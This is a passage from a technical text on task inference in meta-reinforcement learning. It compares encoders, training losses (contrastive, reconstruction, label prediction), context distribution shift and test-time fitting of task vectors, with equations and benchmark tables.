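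The agent in *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) acts on its belief about the task. After each transition, a recurrent encoder updates the mean and variance of a Gaussian over $z$. The policy receives the state and this mean and variance, so its behaviour can change mid-episode. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise reward over the whole period of learning a task, which may span several episodes. Training therefore reinforces exploration to the extent that it leads to more reward later. A separate decoder, used only during training, trains the encoder by predicting past and future states and rewards from $z$.

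The ideal version of this policy, called Bayes-optimal, explores only as long as the information is expected to gain more reward in the time left than exploring gives up. VariBAD learns an approximation because the exact policy is intractable to compute for all but the smallest problems.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared the strategies on a 5 by 5 grid, with a hidden goal anywhere except near the start. Episodes lasted 15 steps, and each step gave a reward of -0.1, or 1 if it ended on the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searched the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode, did as well as a policy that was told the goal's location. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. Posterior sampling took six episodes, because the agent walked to one randomly chosen candidate at a time and often crossed cells it had already ruled out. VariBAD's belief could be read from its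 decoder, whose predicted chance of reward fell to zero in each cell the agent visited without finding the goal. Once the agent found the goal, the variance of $z$ dropped almost to zero.

The same pattern appeared in four simulated locomotion problems. VariBAD adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well only from the third. Two of these problems had just two tasks each, running forwards and running backwards, so they tested how quickly the agent recognised a familiar task. PEARL started late because of how it explored, rather than because its policy was weak. By the later episodes it slightly outperformed a policy that Zintgraf and colleagues had given the true task, probably because the two used different reinforcement learning algorithms. PEARL also needs much less training experience, and Rakelly and colleagues reported that it used 20 to 100 times less than earlier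 methods.

Sampling is still much better than ignoring uncertainty. Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on a point robot that had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it was close. A version that used a single best estimate of $z$ could not solve the problem, because it explored only through random noise in individual actions, which does not carry an agent far in any one direction. Acting on a sampled $z$ takes the agent all the way to a candidate location, and the full version of PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes on average. This result depended on training with rewards that were available everywhere, as only testing used the sparse ones.

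How the encoder combines evidence is a separate choice from what the policy receives. For example, a policy could receive the mean and variance of PEARL's product, or samples from VariBAD's recurrent belief. Some later agents use more than one belief. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces *SimBelief*, which combines a belief about how the current task resembles others with a belief about the task's own details. The first helps the agent explore early in training, and the second is needed for training to converge stably.

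### Selecting and weighting the evidence

TESP, introduced by Lan, Li and colleagues (2019) in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Task Embedding and Shared Policy*, stores only the $M$ episodes with the highest total reward on a new task, whereas PEARL and VariBAD use all the experience. TESP's recurrent encoder turns each stored episode into a vector, and $z$ is the average of these vectors, so it can depend on the order of steps within an episode but not on the order of the episodes. During the first batch of episodes on a new task, $z = 0$ because there is nothing to encode yet. TESP then updates the encoder's weights with three steps of gradient descent while the shared policy stays fixed, so the method lies between an ordinary encoder and test-time fitting.

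Lan and colleagues tested the buffer with a simulated two-jointed arm that reached for target positions. Keeping every episode in the buffer gave similar results for targets from the training region but much worse results for targets outside it. They concluded that low-reward episodes make the embedding worse. That is plausible here because the reward was the negative distance to the target, so the best episodes ended up near it. Discarding low-reward episodes would be a mistake in the corridor, where an episode without any reward rules out every cell the agent visited.

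Transformers can learn how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The mean of PEARL's product is also a weighted average, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 in the earlier example. Hoppmann and Scholz describe a transformer agent, TrMRL, whose task representation is a weighted sum over transitions, with weights that add up to 1. But in PEARL's product, each transition's precision depends on that transition alone, whereas attention sets the weights by comparing transitions. Attention can learn to give a repeated observation less weight and, with information about position, can connect a payout from button C to the press just before it.

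Recent transformer systems differ most in their inputs and the data they need. *TIMRL* (2025) uses a transformer to classify the context, then draws $z$ from a Gaussian reserved for that class, because a single Gaussian is sometimes too simple to cover all tasks. CRAFT, an encoder by Soufi Enavati and colleagues, omits actions from the context. MetaSTAR, which Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, trains on stored data without new interaction. It adds a learned query vector to the end of the sequence, where it gathers information from all earlier steps through attention. The transformer in *Vintix II* (2026) maps context directly to actions, with no separate $z$.

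| System | Input | Output | Data it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMRL | transitions from the current task | a class, then $z$ drawn from that class's Gaussian | tasks that fall into a limited number of classes |
| CRAFT | states and rewards from one or more episodes | mean and variance of $z$ | interaction with the training tasks, but no actions in the context |
| MetaSTAR | states, actions and rewards | $z$ | a stored dataset for each training task |
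| Vintix II | expert demonstrations, or the agent's own experience | the next action | demonstrations of the new task, or a chance to interact with it |

The last column affects how to interpret a result. When *Vintix II* uses demonstrations, someone must already be able to perform the new task, and the model only has to infer what the demonstrator was doing. When it starts from an empty context, it must gather the evidence itself. The context holds 4,096 tokens, which fits at most 40 demonstration episodes of a typical robot-arm task.

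### Leaving out the actions

CRAFT uses one stack of attention layers to process the sequence of states and another to process the rewards. A further attention layer uses the states to weight the rewards, and the result becomes the mean and variance of a five-dimensional $z$. As in VariBAD, the policy receives both the mean and the variance. The encoder leaves out actions because Soufi Enavati and colleagues wanted the inferred task to reflect the environment rather than the habits of whichever policy is acting. Such an encoder could also learn from recordings that lack actions, such as those of a person operating a robot by remote control, although they did not test this.

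They assume that the belief without actions should be close to the full belief if the context is long enough, past and present states are enough to predict rewards, and past states are enough to predict the next state. They consider this assumption safe for Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, because the agent's actions there are high-level movement commands that a reliable controller carries out, and rewards depend mainly on the outcome.

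Dropping actions would not be safe for tasks that differ in what the actions do. Suppose the controls work normally in one task and are reversed in the other. An agent that moves steadily to the right produces the same states in both tasks, by pressing right in the first and left in the second. Only the missing actions would reveal which task it is in. If the agent always began by pressing right, the encoder could identify the task from the direction of the first movement, but it would then rely on knowing the policy, which CRAFT was meant to avoid. Dropping actions does not remove the policy's influence in other tasks either, because the policy still determines which states the agent visits.

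On Meta-World tasks like those in training, CRAFT did better on average than VariBAD and several other baselines. It also improved from the early episodes on a task to the last one, which suggests that it was using the accumulated context. On entirely new tasks, its average success rate was 19%, compared with 10% for VariBAD and 24% for SDVT, an extension of VariBAD. A variant of CRAFT that was also trained to predict the next state, with the actions supplied to the predictor, did worse on average.

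### Whether the belief is really a posterior

The output of such a network may not be a probability distribution that follows Bayes' rule. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the type of model in *Vintix II*. This model is trained to predict the best action from a context, and earlier theory had shown that it would perform posterior sampling if it had unlimited data and capacity. The tests used bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and has no states to keep track of.

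One test replaced a context with another that contains the same information. In the slope family, the posterior depends on the examples only through $\sum xy$ and $\sum x^2$. These sums are 8 and 5 for both the pair $(1,0)$, $(2,4)$ and the pair $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$, so both pairs must lead to the same posterior, in either order. The transformers failed the equivalent test for bandits, because their action probabilities shifted systematically when Chen and colleagues reordered a context or replaced it with an equivalent one.

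In the second test, a model continued a context with actions and rewards that it predicted itself. These predictions add no new information, so on average they should leave the action probabilities unchanged. The test required variants of the model that also predict rewards, and those variants failed too. Networks built to be insensitive to order still showed the violations, so attention to position is not the only cause.

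Even so, the models often got about as much reward as true posterior sampling. Apparently, an approximate summary of the evidence can be enough for good decisions in problems like these. But an encoder's variance is a learned signal for the policy, and it is not guaranteed to measure how likely the agent is to be wrong. Chen and colleagues tested models without an explicit $z$, so we would need similar tests on VariBAD or CRAFT to find out how far the result applies to them.

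### Contexts that say too little

An encoder can only extract information that the context contains. When an agent in the corridor has visited the first cell without finding a reward, three goals are still possible, and a better architecture would not reduce that number. Qian and colleagues call it "MDP ambiguity" when stored data lack the transitions needed to tell which task produced them.

When an agent collects its own context, its current $z$ determines its behaviour, which determines the data used to infer the next $z$. A poor first guess can therefore lead to experience that does nothing to correct it. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) treats the choice of data as part of the problem. Its agent starts with an uninformed $z$ and learns about the task only from rewards, so it must choose values of $z$ that lead to informative episodes without too much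 bad behaviour. VariBAD tries to learn the same balance from its training tasks.

Some evaluations avoid the issue by supplying the context. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (2026), the agent infers $z$ for each test task from a dataset already collected on that task. This measures how well the encoder infers the task from good data, but not whether the agent could have collected that data itself.

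### Contexts from a different policy

An encoder can also fail when it has plenty of evidence, if that evidence was collected differently from its training data. Suppose each training task is to make a robot run in some direction, and a skilled agent recorded the data for each one. In the data for "run left", the robot nearly always runs left, so the encoder can identify the task from the direction of movement without using the rewards. On a new task where the goal is to the left, the agent tries running right and receives poor rewards, but the encoder still returns the $z$ for "run right". Qian and colleagues call this mismatch context distribution shift.

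PEARL has a mild version of this problem. Its actor and critic train on the agent's whole history, including data from old versions of the policy, but its encoder's contexts come only from recent data, which is collected afresh every 1,000 training steps. When Rakelly and colleagues drew contexts from the whole history too, performance fell significantly.

The problem is worse for agents that train entirely on stored data. Qian and colleagues measured it by evaluating each trained agent on ten test tasks, once with a context from stored data for the test task and once with a context the agent collected itself. The table gives average returns, where higher is better. In Ant-Dir, a four-legged robot must run in a certain direction, and in Point-Robot-Sparse, an agent must find a goal and is rewarded only near it. The first four methods are earlier encoders for stored data.

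| Method | Ant-Dir, stored context | Ant-Dir, own context | Point-Robot-Sparse, stored context | Point-Robot-Sparse, own context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 194 | 115 | 28 | 5 |
| CSRO | 141 | 109 | 13 | 4 |
| CORRO | 183 | 149 | 38 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 210 | 140 | 40 | 6 |
| MetaSTAR | 236 | 230 | 42 | 21 |

The networks are the same in both conditions and only the context differs. UNICORN's policy can evidently perform the Point-Robot tasks fairly well when it gets a suitable $z$, so its fall from 40 to 6 is an inference failure in the sense defined earlier. The agent may never have come near the goal, leaving its own context with no rewards and too little evidence to identify the task, or the encoder may have inferred the wrong task from sufficient evidence. Testing the encoder only on self-collected contexts that reached the goal would distinguish these explanations. In Ant-Dir, rewards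 are available throughout, so an encoder error is more likely there.

MetaSTAR trains its encoder to predict what happens next, which should favour features of the task over the data collector's behaviour. It almost closes the gap in Ant-Dir, but its return in Point-Robot-Sparse still falls by half. When the task is to run at a target speed, with rewards at every step, its return falls from −33 to −60, a slightly larger drop than those of FOCAL, CSRO and UNICORN. MetaSTAR also trains its policy differently, on imagined experience and with a penalty for unfamiliar actions, so its better results may partly reflect better exploration.

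Both kinds of failure can occur on familiar tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues predicted two further problems for VariBAD when test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks. The encoder's prior and its way of updating the belief will be wrong, which is an inference failure. The policy may also be unable to interpret a belief unlike those in training, which is an execution failure if no other belief would produce the right behaviour. They suggest using the decoder, which is otherwise unused after training, to detect these problems. If it predicts states and rewards badly, the inferred $z$ does not fit the task. If it predicts them well and the agent still performs poorly, the policy is more likely the cause.

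## What the training objective makes the embedding encode

Encoders with the same architecture can produce very different embeddings if they train on different losses. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) replaced an encoder that averages over transitions with recurrent and transformer encoders, and found no significant benefit on their benchmarks. Changing the loss, however, made a clear difference. Training preserves the differences between tasks that help lower the loss, and the encoder may discard the rest.

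### Gradients from the critic

PEARL has no separate loss for recognising the task. Rakelly and colleagues let the critic's error flow back into the encoder and add a penalty for moving away from the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z\mid c)}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}(z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's output is from the prior. In one dimension, it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. An encoder that ignores the context and always returns the prior has a penalty of 0. The slope posterior from earlier, with mean 8/6 and variance 1/6, has a penalty of 1.37. With $\beta=1$, this embedding lowers the total loss only if it reduces the critic's error by more than 1.37.

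So $z$ keeps differences between tasks that change how much reward follows an action, and may discard the rest. If two poles on a cart differ in length but the same actions earn the same rewards with both, this loss does not separate them. Rakelly and colleagues describe the penalty as a bottleneck that limits $z$ to what the agent needs to adapt, which should reduce overfitting to the training tasks.

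The critic's error also depends on the current policy. Soufi Enavati and colleagues argue that the critic's gradients can tie the embedding to that policy and add the noise of reinforcement learning to the encoder's training. VariBAD and CRAFT therefore block gradients from the policy to the encoder. Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, tested the effect on a simulated walking robot whose physical parameters varied between tasks. When the critic's gradients reached the encoder, the embeddings no longer formed separate clusters and returns fell.

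This damage does not always occur, however. In *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one encoder only on actor and critic losses. The resulting agent had an average return of 238 in Ant-Dir, compared with 217 for FOCAL, and 962 when a half-cheetah had to run forwards or backwards, compared with 1,186 for FOCAL. Both gaps are within the variation between training runs.

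### Predicting rewards and next states

A reconstruction loss trains the encoder together with a decoder. The decoder receives a state, an action and $z$, and predicts the next state and the reward:

$$\|s'-D(s,a,z)\|^2+\lambda\,\big(r-R(s,a,z)\big)^2.$$

VariBAD uses a probabilistic version, which maximises $\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\tau\mid z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z))$ for an experience $\tau$. The embedding $z$ encodes differences that affect what happens next, even if they don't affect reward. The two poles would get different embeddings, because a pole's length changes how it falls.

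An embedding trained by prediction is more likely to miss a difference between tasks when few transitions reveal it. Suppose two tasks differ only in whether a certain door gives a reward, and one transition in 1,000 opens it. A decoder that ignores $z$ can still predict the other 999 perfectly. In *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents*, Mahajan, Tzannetos and colleagues (2023) found that their predictive encoder grouped similar tasks together in a cart-and-pole problem, where the dynamics differ throughout, but not in a problem where the agent must collect the right keys to open a door. They suggest that sparse differences caused the failure, though they did not test this separately.

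### Telling the training tasks apart

Contrastive losses compare embeddings with one another instead of predicting events. FOCAL's loss for a pair of contexts, from tasks $i$ and $j$, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij}=\begin{cases}\|z_i-z_j\|^2 & \text{if } i=j,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta}{\|z_i-z_j\|^n+\epsilon} & \text{if } i\neq j,\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It pulls together embeddings of the same task and pushes the others apart.

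The inverse power matters because a simpler loss that rewards the squared distance between different tasks can favour making some of them indistinguishable. For four tasks on a line from −1 to 1, the squared distances sum to 8.9 if the tasks are evenly spaced, but to 16 if two tasks sit at each end. Li, Yang and Luo observed this kind of collapse on the half-cheetah speed problem. With the squared-distance loss, only 51% of pairs from different tasks were further apart than random points would be on average, compared with 86% for the inverse-square loss, even though the squared-distance loss gave a larger root-mean-square distance.

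A contrastive loss trains the embedding to encode whatever distinguishes one task's dataset from another's. It does not require similar tasks to have similar embeddings, or $z$ to contain enough information to predict rewards. FOCAL assumes that the same action in the same state has a different outcome in every task, so that a single transition identifies the task. Sparse rewards violate this assumption, because most transitions have zero reward in every task.

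Label prediction is a more direct objective, in which a classifier receives $z$ and outputs a probability for each training task. The loss is $-\log p(i\mid z)$ for the correct task $i$. With 20 equally common training tasks, $z$ needs only $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits to make the loss zero, so it can discard everything about how the tasks are related. In the slope family, mistaking slope 1 for slope 1.1 gives the same loss as mistaking it for −2 with the same confidence, even though only the first mistake is nearly harmless.

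Li, Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, UNICORN. One uses label prediction, and the other combines reconstruction with FOCAL's loss. The two performed similarly in most environments, but on a walking robot with varying physical parameters, label prediction averaged 322 and the other version averaged 419. The researchers suspect that 20 training tasks were too few.

### When the embedding identifies the data collector

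Contrastive losses and label prediction both use the dataset a context came from as its task label. An encoder can therefore achieve a low loss by recognising the policy that collected each dataset, as with the running robots described earlier.

Suppose a machine has two buttons. In one task only the left button gives a reward of 1, and in the other only the right button does. Whoever collected each dataset knew the task and pressed the rewarded button 90% of the time. A sound encoder would use the rewards to identify the task, but an encoder could also ignore them and return whichever button the collector pressed more often. With a context of 21 presses, this shortcut is wrong only about one time in a million, so both encoders produce almost perfect clusters and labels.

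The difference matters when a new agent collects its own context. Suppose the right button gives the reward and the agent starts by pressing the left. A sound encoder identifies the task after that one unrewarded press. An encoder that takes the shortcut returns the embedding for "left is rewarded", so the agent keeps pressing left and never finds the reward. Yuan and Lu (2022) point out in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* that FOCAL's encoder can take this kind of shortcut.

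Li, Zhang and colleagues analyse the problem with mutual information, $I$, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. They divide a transition $X$ into $X_b=(s,a)$, which depends mainly on the collector's policy, and $X_t=(r,s')$, which depends on the task once the state and action are known. The chain rule gives

$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;X_t\mid X_b)+I(Z;X_b).$$

The aim is to maximise $I(Z;M)$, where $M$ is the task. Their main theorem shows that, up to a constant, this quantity lies between $I(Z;X_t\mid X_b)$ and $I(Z;X)$. In their analysis, FOCAL maximises the upper bound, CORRO (Yuan and Lu's method) maximises the lower bound, and CSRO maximises a mixture of the two. Raising the upper bound is risky because all of the increase may come from $I(Z;X_b)$, the information $Z$ carries about the collector's behaviour.

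The button machine makes this concrete. The table gives the number of bits for encoders that read a single press and its reward:

| Encoder's output | $I(Z;X)$ | $I(Z;X_b)$ | $I(Z;X_t\mid X_b)$ | $I(Z;M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The button pressed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| The button that pays | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| The reward alone | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

$I(Z;X_t\mid X_b)$ distinguishes the shortcut from the correct answer, but $I(Z;X)$ is the same for both. The last row shows why the words "up to a constant" matter. The reward is 1 in 90% of presses in both tasks, so on its own it carries no information about the task, yet it scores as well as the correct answer on the supposed lower bound. Training can exclude this case by requiring the $z$ from one transition to match or predict other transitions from the same task.

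The correct encoder also shares 0.53 bits of information with the button pressed, because the collectors knew which button gave the reward. A method that removed all information about states and actions would therefore penalise a correct embedding. The loss of useful evidence would be even greater when tasks differ in their dynamics. For example, a heavier robot may reach lower speeds, and the states would show this.

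### Remedies for the confound

CORRO removes the shortcut by changing the comparison. Its encoder embeds individual transitions, which reveal less about the collector than whole episodes do, and then combines them. For a transition with embedding $z$, another from the same task with embedding $z'$, and alternatives $z^*$, it maximises

$$\log\frac{\exp S(z,z')}{\sum_{M^*}\exp S(z,z^*)},$$

where $S$ is a similarity score and the sum runs over the training tasks, with $z^*=z'$ for the correct one. Each of the other alternatives has the same state and action as the original transition, but the reward and next state of a different task. On the button machine, a rewarded left press is compared with an unrewarded left press. Only the reward can separate them.

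Because no one can go back and try the same action in another task, Yuan and Lu train a generative model on all the datasets together to produce plausible outcomes instead. This model can fail when the datasets have few states and actions in common, so they also propose randomising the rewards.

CSRO adds a penalty to FOCAL's loss when $z$ is too predictable from states and actions. UNICORN's main version, which adds a reconstruction loss, gives the decoder the state and action directly, so encoding the data collector's action in $z$ doesn't help reconstruction.

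Li, Zhang and colleagues tested these methods with contexts from the usual collectors and from policies trained on a range of other tasks. The table shows average returns for a half-cheetah running forwards or backwards and for Ant-Dir.

| Method | Half-cheetah, usual collectors | Half-cheetah, other policies | Ant-Dir, usual collectors | Ant-Dir, other policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 1,186 | 861 | 217 | 173 |
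| CORRO | 704 | 245 | 148 | 120 |
| CSRO | 1,180 | 458 | 276 | 233 |
| UNICORN | 1,307 | 1,296 | 267 | 236 |

UNICORN loses almost no performance on the half-cheetah, but CSRO does about as well in Ant-Dir. CORRO's results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because its objective is safer than FOCAL's but it did worse with unfamiliar collectors in five of the six environments. Its generative model is a likely cause, since an objective that excludes the shortcut in principle can still fail if the network approximates it badly. When expert policies collected all the Ant-Dir data, CORRO averaged −4 and FOCAL 229. In the tests by Qian and colleagues described earlier, however, CORRO lost less than FOCAL in Ant-Dir when the agent collected its own context.

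Qian and colleagues' MetaSTAR combines its prediction loss with FOCAL's loss. Their analysis uses $I(Z;X_b\mid M)$, the information the embedding carries about the collector's behaviour once the task is known. This is a better target than $I(Z;X_b)$. On the button machine, it is 0 for the correct encoder and 0.47 for the other two. They prove that it is at most $\epsilon$ if the prediction loss is at most $\epsilon$ and the embedding is calibrated. An embedding is calibrated if its distribution for a task stays close to a fixed one whichever policy collected the context. But this assumption is already close to the desired conclusion, and a low loss on stored data cannot establish that it holds for policies absent from those data.

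More varied data can help with any of these losses. If the collectors had pressed only the rewarded button, every reward in the data would be 1 and the rewards would contain no evidence about the task. Li, Yang and Luo found that mixed-quality data produced better policies than expert data on some robots, and they suggest this was because the tasks' states and actions overlapped.

### Consistency over several steps

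Nakhaei and colleagues train $z$ by predicting several steps ahead in a learned description of the state, $x=F(s)$. Starting from $\hat x_t=F(s_t)$, a model $D$ repeatedly predicts the next latent state, and the loss is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\Big(\|D(\hat x_{t+h},a_{t+h},z)-x_{t+h+1}\|^2+\big(R(\hat x_{t+h},a_{t+h},z)-r_{t+h}\big)^2\Big).$$

They use $H=5$. The targets $x_{t+h+1}$ come from a slowly updated copy of $F$, and gradients do not flow through them.

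Predicting further ahead gives more weight to small differences that accumulate. If a predicted position drifts by 0.01 per step, its squared error is 0.0001 after one step and 0.0025 after five. The loss also lets $F$ discard details of the observation that do not help predict later latent states or rewards. If a difference between tasks appears only in those details, or only after more than five steps, $z$ may not encode it.

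If $F$ gave every state the same vector, the next latent state would be trivial to predict. Reward prediction guards against this, because a constant vector contains no information about how rewards vary with the state. This protection is probably weaker when nearly all rewards are zero.

On a half-cheetah with varying torso length and target speed, this loss matched individual dimensions of $z$ to those two factors better than one-step reconstruction did. Adding a contrastive loss made the factors easier to recover from $z$. Predicting the raw state over multiple steps worked less well, which suggests that the learned state description adds a benefit beyond that of the longer horizon.

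### What a poor embedding can cost

Nakhaei and colleagues also bound the effect of using $z$ in place of the true task label $i$. They assume that $z$ is nearly as informative as $i$ for predicting what happens next. Formally, for every latent state $x$ and action $a$,

$$\|\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a,z)-\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a,i)\|_1\le\epsilon_P,\qquad |\hat R(x,a,z)-\hat R(x,a,i)|\le\epsilon_R,$$

where $\hat P$ and $\hat R$ are the model's predictions of the next latent state and the reward. The value of a policy is its expected sum of discounted rewards. Using $z$ instead of $i$ then changes the model's estimate of this value by at most

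$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward.

The first term adds up an error of $\epsilon_R$ at every step, with later steps discounted. The second has a larger coefficient because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect all the rewards that follow. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the bound is $100\,\epsilon_R+9{,}900\,\epsilon_P$. An $\epsilon_P$ of 0.01 allows an error of 99, even though no policy can have a value above 100. The full theorem adds similar terms for information lost by $F$ and for errors that the model would make even with the true label.

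When $z$ is a poor substitute for the label, the epsilons grow and the bound soon becomes uninformative. The bound can also be uninformative when $z$ is a good substitute, because if the model predicts a single next vector instead of spreading probability over several, even a slight difference between two predictions gives $\epsilon_P$ its maximum value of 2. The experiments therefore measure ordinary distances between predicted vectors, not the quantities in the theorem. On the transitions used for training, the error from inferring the task was usually the largest of the three by that measure.

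The bound concerns the accuracy of the value estimate, not the quality of the policy. Suppose the encoder identifies that pressing the right button gives a reward, but the policy ignores $z$ and always presses the left one. The model correctly predicts a value of 0, so its error is 0 even though the agent gets no reward. The bound does not rule out this kind of execution failure.

The bound also does not cover how the agent gathers its context. It assumes $z$ is fixed once the context is complete, but in the tests the agent updates $z$ at every step. It also gives no reason to expect small epsilons on an unseen task, for which the model had no label $i$ during training.

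### Embeddings from a population of agents

Mahajan and colleagues define similarity by which agents can solve each task. In their setting, a task is a starting state with a goal, and an attempt either succeeds or fails. Let $O_i$ be 1 if an agent drawn at random from a population solves task $i$, and 0 otherwise. The similarity of two tasks is

$$I(O_i;O_j)=H(O_i)-H(O_i\mid O_j),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Tasks are similar if an agent's result on one helps to predict its result on the other.

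For example, suppose a quarter of the agents can't pick up any keys, a quarter can pick up only blue ones, a quarter only yellow ones, and a quarter both. Two doors that each need a blue key have a similarity of 1 bit. A door that needs a blue key and a door that needs a yellow key have a similarity of 0. A door that needs both keys, which only a quarter of the agents can open, has a similarity of 0.31 bits with either of the single-key doors.

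A network then learns an embedding $E_i$ for each task by comparing tasks. If task 1 is more similar to task 2 than to task 3, the network minimises $\log(1+e^{-g})$, where $g=\langle E_1,E_2\rangle-\langle E_1,E_3\rangle$, which pushes the first inner product above the second. A second loss of the same form, with $g=\|E_{\text{hard}}\|-\|E_{\text{easy}}\|$, gives harder tasks longer vectors. The inner products therefore encode only how tasks rank by similarity, and the norms only how they rank by difficulty.

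These embeddings encode only the differences between tasks that affect which agents succeed, so they depend on the population of agents. When Mahajan and colleagues used agents that could not pick up keys, the tasks fell into just two clusters: those that needed keys, which no agent could solve, and those that needed only navigation. Mutual information also does not distinguish positive from negative relationships. If half the agents could only push and the other half could only pull, success at pushing would imply failure at pulling, so the two tasks would count as highly similar.

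The network computes $E_i$ from the task's starting state, which already describes the task, so it does not infer a hidden task from episodes. Mahajan and colleagues used the embeddings to predict an agent's success on a new task. They observed the agent on up to 20 other tasks and based the prediction on its results on those whose embeddings were close to the new task's. The predictions were nearly as accurate as those based on the agent's true probability of success.

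### When a cluster plot is good evidence

Papers on task embeddings often include a plot made with t-SNE, a method for arranging high-dimensional vectors on a page so that near neighbours tend to stay together. Each point is the embedding of one context, coloured by task. Nakhaei and colleagues point out that such plots are qualitative and sensitive to the method's settings. The distances between clusters are also an unreliable measure of how similar the tasks are.

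A more serious problem is that the shortcut on the button machine would produce two perfect clusters. If each task's contexts come from its own collector, clear clusters show only that $z$ distinguishes the datasets. Clusters are better evidence if the tasks are new and each cluster contains contexts from several policies, including the agent's own. Even then, they don't show that the policy can use $z$. On a hopping robot with varying physical parameters, Qian and colleagues present clear clusters for MetaSTAR and more disordered ones for the earlier methods. But when the agents collected their own contexts, MetaSTAR's average return on that robot was 279, compared with 289 for UNICORN.

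Comparing the distances between embeddings with known task parameters is more informative. On a half-cheetah problem with sparse rewards, Qian and colleagues found that MetaSTAR gave similar embeddings to unseen tasks with similar target speeds. This could help the policy interpolate between tasks. But a skilled data-collecting policy runs at about the target speed, so an encoder that only measured the robot's speed could produce the same pattern. Repeating the comparison with contexts from robots running at other speeds would help to rule this out.

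Disentanglement scores measure how well individual dimensions of $z$ match the true factors. They are less subjective than plots, but an embedding with a low score can still be useful. Rotating every $z$ in the same way can lower the score by mixing torso length and speed across all the dimensions, yet the conditioned network can undo the rotation in its first layer and produce the same actions.

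## Fitting a new task's vector by search, and how the routes compare

Whatever loss it trains on, an encoder has only one pass in which to find a new task's vector. Test-time fitting searches for the vector instead, and can keep adjusting it until it explains the new task's examples. The conditioned network's weights $\theta$ stay frozen, and the search looks for the $z$ that makes the known outputs most probable:

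$$z^* = \arg\max_z J(z), \qquad J(z) = \sum_{(x,y)\in C} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z),$$

where $C$ holds the new task's examples.

If the network is differentiable, gradient ascent can do this. From a starting vector $z_0$, it repeats

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \alpha\, \nabla J(z_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Stored embeddings train by the same kind of update, but here only the new task's vector changes.

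In the slope family, the gradient for the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ is $8-5z$. Starting at 0 with $\alpha=0.1$, the search moves to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and converges to the least-squares answer, 1.6. It converges to the Bayesian answer, 1.33, only if the objective also includes the log of the prior, $-z^2/2$, which changes the gradient to $8-6z$.

Neither answer is better for every task. With inputs of 1 and 2, the squared error of the least-squares slope averages 0.2 whatever the true slope is. The error of the Bayesian estimate averages 0.17 over slopes drawn from the prior, but 0.83 when the true slope is 5, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. The Bayesian estimate has the lower average error only when the true slope is between about −1.5 and 1.5. Fitting by likelihood alone is therefore slightly less accurate on typical tasks in this family, but much more accurate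 on unusual ones.

### What search can correct

Suppose an encoder's last layer limits its output to values between −1 and 1, and a new task has slope 5. For the noiseless examples $(1,5)$ and $(2,10)$, the encoder can return at most 1, so the network predicts at most 3 at $x=3$ instead of 15. The gradient is now $25-5z$. If the search starts from an encoder output of 1, it moves to 3, 4 and 4.5 and converges to 5, which gives the correct prediction. This works because the decoder multiplies $z$ by $x$, so it can apply any slope.

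A learned decoder may not be able to do this. The network from the earlier example of execution failure treats every $z$ above 2 as 2. The first step still moves $z$ from 1 to 3, but the output no longer depends on $z$ there, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. The network predicts 2 and 4 for the two examples instead of 5 and 10, a total squared error of 45.

If that remaining error is large, execution may have failed or the search may have been poor. This check is useful because it doesn't require the answer to the test question. A good fit is less informative because, with two or three examples and hundreds of numbers in $z$, many vectors may fit the examples but give different outputs for the next input.

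### The amortisation gap

The loss from using one encoder pass in place of a separate optimisation is known as the amortisation gap. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, define it by comparing the encoder's output $q_\phi$ with $q^*$, the best distribution of the same type for that particular case. For a context $C$ with true posterior $p(z\mid C)$, the gap is

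$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z\mid C)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q^*(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z\mid C)\big).$$

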